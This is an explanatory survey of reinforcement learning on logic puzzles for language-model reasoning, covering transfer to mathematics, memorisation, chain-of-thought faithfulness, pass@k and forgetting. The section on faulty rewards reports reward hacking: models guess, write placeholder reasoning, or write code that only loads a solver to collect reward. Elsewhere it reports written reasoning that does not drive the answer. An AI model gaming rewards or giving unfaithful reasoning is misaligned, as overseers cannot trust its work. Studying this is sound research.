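Logic-RL used a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, which was more stable than GRPO in the team's tests. It also subtracted a small penalty, 0.001 times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. This penalty discourages the model from drifting, which might limit forgetting, but it is optional. Xie and colleagues found that removing it sometimes helped, especially with a strong starting model, and Sun and Meel's training objective has no such term.

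### Why puzzles suit this method

A program can generate unlimited puzzles, so the model can train on new ones whose solutions it is unlikely to have read during pretraining. Adjustable difficulty matters too, because the model learns nothing from a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. Xie and colleagues varied the number of islanders from two to eight and the number of logical operations in a statement from one to four. They considered ordinary mathematics collections less suitable because researchers can't control how the difficulty of the problems varies.

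*SynLogic* covers 35 types of task, including Sudoku, ciphers and scheduling problems, and limits the difficulty of each. At the hardest level, DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini could still solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. At the easiest, ordinary chat models succeeded no more than half the time. The team made the puzzles easier for a 7B model, but it still never solved any puzzles of eight types, including Minesweeper, so they dropped those types from its training set.

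A puzzle with exactly one solution is easy to check, but a model can still earn rewards by guessing. A random guess is right one time in four on a two-person Knights and Knaves puzzle, one time in 256 on an eight-person puzzle, and one time in two on a yes-or-no question. Sun and Meel therefore gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. A random guess on a yes-or-no question then scores slightly less than zero on average, which is worse than answering "I don't know".

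### Faulty rewards and faulty checkers

Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Under Logic-RL's early rules, the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or wrote phrases such as "thinking process here" in place of reasoning. Xie and colleagues tightened the rules until they considered the reward "nearly unhackable". The reward still checks only the layout and the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer earns the full 3 points.

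Some studies also reward the steps toward an answer. *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gave credit for deductions that matched a valid partial solution. Sun and Meel trained models to translate puzzles into formulas for a logic solver, and gave an extra point if the final formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. Without that point, a model learned to collect the small reward for using a solver by writing code that only loaded the solver and printed a message. Its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%.

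The checking program may be wrong too. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) provides generators and checkers for 36 types of puzzle. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two of these checkers accepted only one stored solution and rejected other valid ones. The study also discarded the crosswords, because the generator had filled in some letters arbitrarily. Language models are also likely to make errors when they write checkers, and *AutoLogi* (2025) found errors in about 3% of its checks. Such errors do more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns to avoid correct reasoning.

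### What Logic-RL achieved

Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small open-weight model already trained to follow instructions. They trained it for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles solved by this model and two other reasoning models of the time, by number of people in the puzzle.

| People in the puzzle | Qwen 7B before training | Qwen 7B after training | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
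|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| 3 | 40 | 99 | 73 | 98 |
| 4 | 25 | 94 | 77 | 97 |
| 5 | 11 | 92 | 78 | 95 |
| 6 | 6 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| 7 | 2 | 80 | 88 | 89 |
| 8 | 1 | 67 | 83 | 83 |
| Average | 19 | 89 | 81 | 94 |

The eight-person result is the most informative, because the model had never trained on puzzles of that size. Its accuracy fell gradually from six people to eight, so it had learned a procedure that still worked on larger puzzles, though less reliably. A later section discusses whether such gains reflect reasoning or memorised shortcuts.

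Over the first 1,000 training steps, the model's responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it increasingly checked its earlier reasoning and tried alternatives. The puzzles came without worked solutions, so it was not copying these habits from the training data. The habits developed gradually, and some were visible by the tenth training step. Length itself probably did not improve performance. Xie and colleagues compared two other runs and found that one model improved while its responses became slightly shorter, whereas the other's responses kept getting longer without any improvement.

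Xie and colleagues also tested the model on two American mathematics competitions, the AIME and the easier AMC, and reported relative gains of 125% and 38%. Their charts show the number of problems solved rising from 4 to about 9 on the AIME and from 29 to about 40 on the AMC. The AIME questions came from four years of the competition, which would be 120 problems if the team used both of each year's papers. The score would then have risen from about 3% to 7.5%. Successive AIME counts during training were 4, 3, 6, 6, 8 and 10, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

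The model did not train on mathematics in this experiment, so the improvement is evidence of transfer. But the model might have improved because it learned to work for longer and present a clear answer, which it could also have learned from practice on other material. Xie and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and that the results may not extend to large-scale mathematics or programming.

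### Which puzzles help with mathematics

Wong and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on seven types of puzzle, and one more copy on all of them together. They then gave each copy seven mathematics tests. The table shows the average over all seven tests and the scores on three of them. (In a nonogram, numbers beside a grid tell the solver which squares to fill in. In a cryptarithm, letters stand for the digits of a sum. A zebra puzzle gives clues about who lives in which house.)

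| Training puzzles | Average | AIME 2024 | Gaokao 2024 | Minerva-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 13.3 | 33.0 | 26.5 |
| Zebra | 44.0 | 10.0 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Sudoku | 44.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 | 24.3 |
| Cryptarithm | 45.0 | 13.3 | 30.8 | 22.4 |
| Magic square | 45.2 | 16.7 | 35.2 | 21.3 |
| Graph connectivity | 45.3 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Knights and Knaves | 45.8 | 20.0 | 39.6 | 23.2 |
| Nonogram | 46.8 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 23.5 |
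| All seven | 48.2 | 20.0 | 47.3 | 24.3 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that varied puzzles teach general skills, such as eliminating impossible options and checking that a solution is consistent. The model trained on all seven puzzle types had the highest average score, 3.7 points above the original model's. But its gains came almost entirely from the three smallest tests: AIME, AMC and Gaokao (the Chinese university entrance examination). Its AIME score rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, which is two more problems out of 30. On the four larger tests, its score rose by 0.9 points on one and fell on the other three. All eight training runs lowered the score on Minerva-MATH.

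The effects also varied by area of mathematics. Scores in applied and computational mathematics fell slightly after training on any type of puzzle. Training on number grids such as Sudoku sometimes lowered scores in logic and the foundations of mathematics, even though solving these puzzles takes logic. Nonograms helped most with geometry. When Wong and colleagues grouped problems by difficulty, they found that scores improved most on problems of medium difficulty and changed little or fell slightly on the easiest and hardest. They suggest that easy problems need recall more than deduction, and that the hardest need specialised tricks that puzzles don't teach.

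### Hard mathematics and the loss of backtracking

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues tested transfer to much harder mathematics in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (May 2026). They used OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no earlier RL, and trained it only on four types of grid puzzle. The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so they began with supervised training on correct solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then used RL with GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

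They report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@32, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@1 can rise just because the model more often solves problems it could already solve, so the team relied mainly on pass@32 to judge whether the model could solve new ones.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
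|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After supervised training | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| After RL with novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Supervised training accounts for nearly all of the improvement on AIME, and RL for only a small part. The model was imitating a strong reasoner's solutions, and it learned that reasoner's habits of planning and checking along with the logic of the puzzles. The results therefore show that a way of reasoning can carry over from puzzles to mathematics. RL contributed more on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, although the success rate of a single attempt barely changed even there.

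To find out what RL had changed, the team trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning as, for example, computing, checking, hypothesising or backtracking. After ordinary RL, the longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking was twice as long on average, but hypothesising became 70% less frequent and backtracking 80% less frequent. Maniparambil and colleagues think this is because the model had become good at choosing the right approach to the training puzzles, so exploring alternatives rarely helped. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach is more likely to fail, and the model had become less likely to try another.

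Their remedy is a bonus for correct solutions that are unusual.

1. Take a correct response and find the 100 tokens that the supervised model, frozen before RL began, would have considered least likely.
2. Average the negative logarithms of those tokens' probabilities. The less likely the tokens, the higher this novelty score, s.
3. Compare s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for all correct responses to the same puzzle, and limit the result z = (s − μ)/σ to between −2 and 2.
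4. Add 0.1 × z to the reward.

The bonus can therefore change a reward by at most 0.2, and wrong answers never receive it. It restored backtracking to its level before RL and hypothesising to about 60% of its earlier level, and pass@32 rose to 36%. But it also weakened performance on some of the training puzzles. On Bridges, in which the solver links islands on a grid, accuracy was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it.

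The evidence for the bonus is suggestive but thin. The two RL models solved 20 OlymMATH-Hard problems in common. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 others and the ordinary one solved 9 others. If each of those 25 problems were equally likely to go to either model, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time. The proposed explanation also covers few of the cases. On the 16 problems that only it solved, the model trained with the bonus succeeded in 24 of 512 attempts. The recovery patterns that the team had looked for appeared in only 3 of those 24, though they were even rarer in failed attempts. Maniparambil and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove causation and that they tested only one model.

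### Larger puzzle collections

Training on *SynLogic* alone raised a 32B model's score on AIME 2024 from 4.5% to 19.6%, and a 7B model's from 0.3% to 10.0%. Both were raw pretrained models, so some of this gain probably came from learning how to answer questions at all. The instruction-following versions of the 32B and 7B models scored 10.0% and 6.3%, respectively. A 32B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 72.6%.

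The model in *Enigmata* did better than o1 and o3-mini-high on the project's own puzzle test. Its training also included mathematics problems, both before and during RL, so its mathematics results cannot show what the puzzles contributed. Reasoning Gym, another collection of puzzle generators, includes a version of Knights and Knaves in which the islanders are sages and fools. *ReSyn* (2026) automatically builds new puzzle environments with their checkers.

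Sun and Meel trained a stronger and more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, on yes-or-no logic puzzles with access to solvers, then tested it on *Enigmata*'s puzzles, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. On AIME 2025 it rose only from 86.7% to 88.3%, or four more correct attempts out of 240. The model had little room to improve on AIME because it could already solve 28 of the 30 problems in at least one of eight attempts. The puzzle gain partly reflects the solvers. A model trained to use programming tools in general, without rewards for using solvers correctly, reached 47.9% on the same puzzles.

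### Reinforcement learning at laboratory scale

The large laboratories have used the same basic method with far more computing power, and it clearly works. Frontier models trained with verifiable rewards are nearly perfect on AIME, according to Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*. In Sun and Meel's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.5% of *Enigmata*'s puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 70.9%, both well ahead of the specially trained 9B model. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles that people had written for an online forum, including riddles, ciphers and wordplay as well as logic problems. Seventeen of the puzzles were not solved by any of the nine models in the study.

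These scores don't show how much logic puzzles contributed, because the laboratories train on mathematics, code and many other tasks at once. Credit is hard to assign for Seed1.5-Thinking, a ByteDance model with 200 billion weights. Chen and colleagues report that adding their puzzles to its training improved its results on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. But the model's own report, *Seed1.5-Thinking*, attributes its GPQA gain largely to training on mathematics. Both may be right, and only a comparison of training runs with and without the puzzles could separate the two effects.

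*SynLogic* includes a smaller comparison of this kind. The team trained two 32B models for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code, and the other on mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

| Test | Mathematics and code | With logic puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied reasoning tasks) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
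| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.2 | 57.5 |

The puzzles helped most on the first two tests, from which the team had borrowed some task types but no exact questions. On the other tests, the gains were between 1 and 2.5 points. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain there equals less than half a problem.

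## Whether the gains are reasoning or shortcuts

A model can score higher on a logic test without getting better at deduction. It may have learned clues that tend to go with the right label, or memorised puzzles from its training data. It may write out an argument that has no effect on its answer. RL may only make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Researchers have tested all these possibilities, mostly on small models.

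### Statistical cues

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied BERT, a small language model from 2018, on deliberately simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is happy") and rules ("If Alice is happy and careful, she is sad"), then asks whether another statement about Alice follows. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't matter. Each problem uses at most 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and takes at most six reasoning steps to solve.

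BERT is large enough for this task, because the team worked out by hand a set of weights with which it solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then trained BERT on examples generated by two programs. The rule-first program draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The label-first program chooses at random which statements will be true, then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either program can produce any problem in the collection, and the correct way to solve a problem is the same for both. The table shows BERT's accuracy by number of steps, where guessing would give 50%.

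| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

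A model that had learned to deduce would do about equally well in every row. Even after training on both kinds of problem, a small change to the label-first program brought the failure back.

BERT used the number of rules as one of its cues. The more rules a problem has, the more statements follow from it. In the rule-first set, the answer was "true" for half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. When the researchers rebalanced the training set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules, BERT's accuracy on six-step label-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

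Removing every such cue is impractical. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 91% had the answer "true", and among those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length, 99% did. To balance the answers for that one combination, the program would have to generate at least 56 times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that these cues are inherent in logic problems and do not come from careless design.

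BERT had to answer without writing intermediate steps, so the experiment does not establish that later models, which do write them, depend on the same cues. But it does show that near-perfect accuracy on new problems from the training generator is weak evidence of reasoning. Results on problems from other sources are more informative. Training on RuleTaker, whose program also generates rules first, did not help T5 on FLD, as one would expect if T5 had learned RuleTaker's cues. ALT, whose distractors make surface cues less useful, raised scores on human-written questions by about nine points, and cues specific to its generator can't easily explain that gain.

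### Memorised puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on Knights and Knaves puzzles, usually 1,000 of a given size. They then made small changes to the training puzzles, such as replacing one islander's statement, and tested the models again. If a model solves a puzzle but fails on the changed version, it has probably memorised the answer. Their measure is:

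Memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 5 of them after the change. Its score is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Later it solves 90 and still solves 40 of them after the change. Its score is now 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.50. The model has memorised more puzzles, but its consistency has also risen, from 25% to 44%.

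Llama followed this pattern, with its memorisation score rising during training while its solutions became more consistent. On eight-person training puzzles, the fine-tuned models scored around 0.5. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more failures than changing its wording, except when the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. The models solved almost none of those puzzles. They apparently kept to the usual meanings and ignored the stated premise, which is a serious fault in deduction.

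Yet the models also became better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on the other sizes. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost no eight-person puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them, with only the answers and no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, so it can't have done this by recalling them. It had both memorised puzzles and learned something general about solving them.

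It is less clear what Llama learned from. The researchers also trained it on answers that each misidentified at least one islander, and it still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the identities those answers got right. GPT-4o-mini improved when up to half of its training answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

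The Logic-RL team used the same memorisation score to compare RL with supervised fine-tuning. For the supervised version, the team had the original model answer puzzles, then fine-tuned it on its shortest correct responses. This raised its accuracy on new puzzles slightly, while its memorisation score rose quickly. RL raised accuracy much more, with little or no increase in memorisation. The comparison is not quite even, because short responses are less likely to include the checking and backtracking that the RL model was free to develop.

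Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules of a task after training. In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new values. With a king, a 4 and two 2s, one solution under the training rule is (10 + 2) × (4 − 2). Under the test rule, the king counts as 13, so the same method gives 30, and a correct solution is 13 × 2 − 4 ÷ 2.

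In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It trains with compass directions ("north") and then has to use relative ones ("left"). Both tasks have a text version and one with images. The table shows the success rate of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under the changed rules. For navigation, this rate is the share of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
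| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT lowered performance in every case and RL raised it. The model probably scored only 1.3% because it had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt said.

The title overstates the evidence. Chu and colleagues had already given the "before" model some SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise its output format before RL could work. RL improved scores on the card game by only three or four points. SFT also doesn't always lead to memorisation, since training on ALT's proofs improved results on human-written tests, and supervised training on DeepSeek's puzzle solutions produced nearly all of Maniparambil and colleagues' gain on AIME. The risk of memorisation is greatest when all the training answers follow a single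 rule, because the model can then get them right without using the rule in the prompt.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

If a model's chain of thought doesn't influence its answer, a sound-looking argument there is not evidence that the model reasoned well. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the answer depends on it.

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned three models separately on medical examination questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Only the GSM8K training data included reasoning steps. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K when they had to write out their reasoning.

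| Model | Before | After MedQA | After CosmosQA | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 80.2 | 69.8 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 91.8 |

Every run lowered accuracy on GSM8K, even training on GSM8K itself, but GPT-4 lost much less than Llama. The largest drop was on MedQA, where Llama's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 64.2% to 16.0% after training on CosmosQA. When it answered directly, its accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 50.1%. It had kept most of its medical knowledge, but writing out its reasoning now made its answers far worse. In one example, it wrote nearly the same sentence about the patient's blurry vision and pain ten times before answering.

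To measure faithfulness, the team adapted three tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

- Cutting short: they remove the last part of the reasoning and ask for an answer. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the missing steps.
- Filler: they replace the later steps with rows of dots. Again, an unchanged answer suggests that those steps had no influence.
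- Paraphrasing: they reword the later steps. Here an unchanged answer is a good sign, because it suggests that the model relies on the argument and not on the exact words.

The researchers cut, replaced or reworded the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Llama's reasoning became less faithful after fine-tuning, especially on MedQA and CosmosQA. The two GPT models changed little. GPT-4's reasoning was already less faithful than the smaller models' by these tests, but this may only mean that it could solve the questions without writing much. If an answer stays the same without some of the steps, those steps may have misrepresented how the model reached it, or they may simply have been unnecessary.

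Even before fine-tuning, Llama's answer could contradict its reasoning. On the question about the patient with blurry vision, the original model's reasoning supported a diagnosis of herpes simplex, but its answer was herpes zoster.

These results apply mainly to training on bare answers, which gives a model practice at answering without reasoning. We can't infer from them what training on full proofs would do. The evidence on RL is mixed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) applies RL to small models on tasks from Reasoning Gym, then measures whether the reasoning affects the answer and can be checked by another model. RL tended to improve both measures on tasks such as advanced geometry, and improved them more where the reasoning became longer. But rewarding correct answers does not guarantee either result.

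### Whether RL adds new solutions

It remains unclear what RL adds to a model. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

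| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@8 | 55% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model can solve more problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families and RL algorithms, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

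However, a high pass@k can come from guessing. An eight-person Knights and Knaves puzzle has 256 possible answers, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 63%. When k is large, researchers therefore need to either use questions whose answers are hard to guess or check the reasoning as well.

It is also hard to define what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in principle the base model can already produce any solution. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 98%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. In practice the model can now prove something that it couldn't before, though one could also say that RL has only made an existing solution more likely.

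Defenders of RL also reply that short training runs give a model too little time to find unfamiliar solutions. The best evidence on this comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which takes problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and retests them after each pass through the training data. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards.) Some of them became solvable, including some on a test unrelated to the training set. But as training went on, the model also lost the ability to solve more and more other problems, so the total it could solve could fall even as it gained new ones. On this evidence, longer training isn't enough by itself, and the choice of problems matters too. When the researchers updated the model only on problems that it had failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

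Luck may account for some of the newly solvable problems. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and may then solve it within the next 256 attempts without any training.

A model also learns nothing through RL from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Maniparambil and colleagues likewise present their puzzle results as evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. But much of the gain in those results came from imitating a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues agree that this can add abilities.

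*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model fails to solve, because a higher pass@1 can hide such losses. These losses matter most when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one. The paper's own method gained most of its advantage by avoiding them, though the evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics tests.

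Researchers have also looked for changes inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable link with reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. The paper presents them as evidence that RL builds new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a study of arithmetic, where RL changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of errors. These findings are compatible because the first concerns features linked to reasoning and the second concerns how the model represents errors. The 13 features could also have been present in the base model, serving some other purpose.

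Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when trained with spurious rewards, which are random or favour wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the training probably strengthens a useful habit the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. When choosing a model for Logic-RL, Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing Python even when they penalised some of its formatting. They chose a different Qwen model, but without a comparison run under random rewards, it is hard to say how much of its gain in mathematics came from the logic of the puzzles.

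The 2026 work makes the strict version of Yue and colleagues' claim doubtful, because RL does seem to let models solve some problems they could not solve before. It also confirms that ordinary RL can make a model lose the ability to solve others. Neither finding establishes a limit for current frontier models, whose training is far longer and more varied than in these experiments. Outside researchers cannot test those models in this way because they do not have access to the same model before and after RL.

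### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of a reasoning gain would have to include several things that most of these studies examine separately:

- Problems from a different source than the training set, and altered versions of the training problems in which the right answer changes. Some should change a rule or definition, as Chu and colleagues did with the value of a king.
- Comparison runs that use the same base model and the same amount of training but contain no useful lesson in logic. One might give random rewards, and another might practise only the answer format.
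- Checks on the reasoning itself, both of whether each step is valid and of whether changing a step changes the answer.
- Results for one attempt and for many, on questions that are hard to guess, with counts of the problems gained and lost. A second set of attempts by the base model would show how many of those changes are due to chance.
- Enough problems and repeated training runs to tell a real gain from noise.

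## How much models forget when trained to reason

The usual way to measure forgetting is to give a model the same test before and after fine-tuning and compare the two scores. But the score can stay the same while many of the answers change. A model might do as follows on ten questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
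| After | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

The model answers six questions correctly before training and six after. It has learned to answer questions 7, 8 and 10 but can no longer answer 2, 4 and 5, which are half of the questions it could answer before.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the changes question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. In the example, both are 30%. They argue that gains don't make up for losses, because someone who relied on the model for one fact isn't helped if it has learned a different one. If a lawyer had found a model reliable on a certain kind of question, an unchanged average wouldn't show that it had become worse at answering them.

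Averaging over several tests can hide losses too. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, checks for forgetting with five tests. Four are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, and the fifth, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. If a model's IFEval score fell by 30 points and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 6. The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options without having it write anything, so they can't detect a loss of the ability to write out a solution.

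### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some changes on a multiple-choice test are due to luck. A model that guessed right the first time and wrong the second hasn't forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such cases:

Corrected forgetting = F − [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b)

F is the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong, k is the number of options, and a and b are the model's accuracy before and after training. Negative results count as zero.

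Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the proportions are the same as in the example above.

1. Before training, the model gets 400 questions wrong. Random guesses among four options are wrong three times for every time they are right, so the model probably also guessed about 133 answers correctly.
2. That leaves 467 questions that it really knew.
3. After training, it gets 40% of all questions wrong. If the same goes for the 133 lucky answers, 53 of them turn wrong by chance.
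4. The model lost 300 answers in total, so it forgot about 247, or 24.7% of the test. This is slightly more than half of what it knew.

(The paper's own illustration, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, comes to 8% by this formula, not the 6% that it states.)

The weak point is step 3, which treats the questions the model guesses on after training as unrelated to those it guessed on before, though they are probably mostly the same ones. If training changed nothing and the model guessed again on the same 533 questions, about 100 answers would go from right to wrong. The formula would subtract only 53 of these, leaving 4.7% apparent forgetting.

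In practice the error seems to be smaller, perhaps because models tend to repeat their guesses. Intellect-2, a 32B model in the study, hardly changed during its extra training, and its corrected forgetting was only 1.3%. Harmon and colleagues found the same trends with a stricter measure, which counts a question as known or forgotten only if two runs of the model agree, but differences of a few percentage points still mean little.

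### What the mapping study found

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high if it is above 20%. The table shows some of their results as percentages of all questions. "Known before" leaves out estimated lucky guesses.

| Model | Further training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained | Logic forgotten | Logic gained |
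|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 4.8 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.1 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| QwQ-32B | RL for reasoning | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
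| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, with RL | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| s1.1-7B | A few worked solutions | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Many solutions, mixed subjects | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron code model, 7B | Many programming solutions | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 13.7 |
| OpenMath2-8B | Many mathematics solutions | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 24.2 | 6.0 |

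Most of the reasoning models forgot less than 10% and gained more than they lost, especially in logic. These losses are not catastrophic, but they are large enough to matter. For example, s1.1-7B lost correct answers on 7.7% of the questions and gained them on 9.1%, so the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 62.1% to 63.5%. A comparison of averages would show only a small improvement and no forgetting.

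The gains may also overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. The two R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B started from models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of what such models gain comes from learning to respond properly to a question. The s1.1 models started from versions that already followed instructions, so the smaller model's 13.8% gain in logic is better evidence of improved reasoning.

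Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is the exception among the models trained to reason directly from a base model, having lost more than two-fifths of its base model's knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often failed to follow instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. It was also limited to 4,096 tokens, while other models could generate up to 32,768. Its losses were less extreme when a second language model extracted the intended answers. The starting model does not explain the loss, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has the same "known before" figures in every subject but forgot only 8.7%.

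The amount of forgetting also varies by subject, as these results for two of the reasoning models show.

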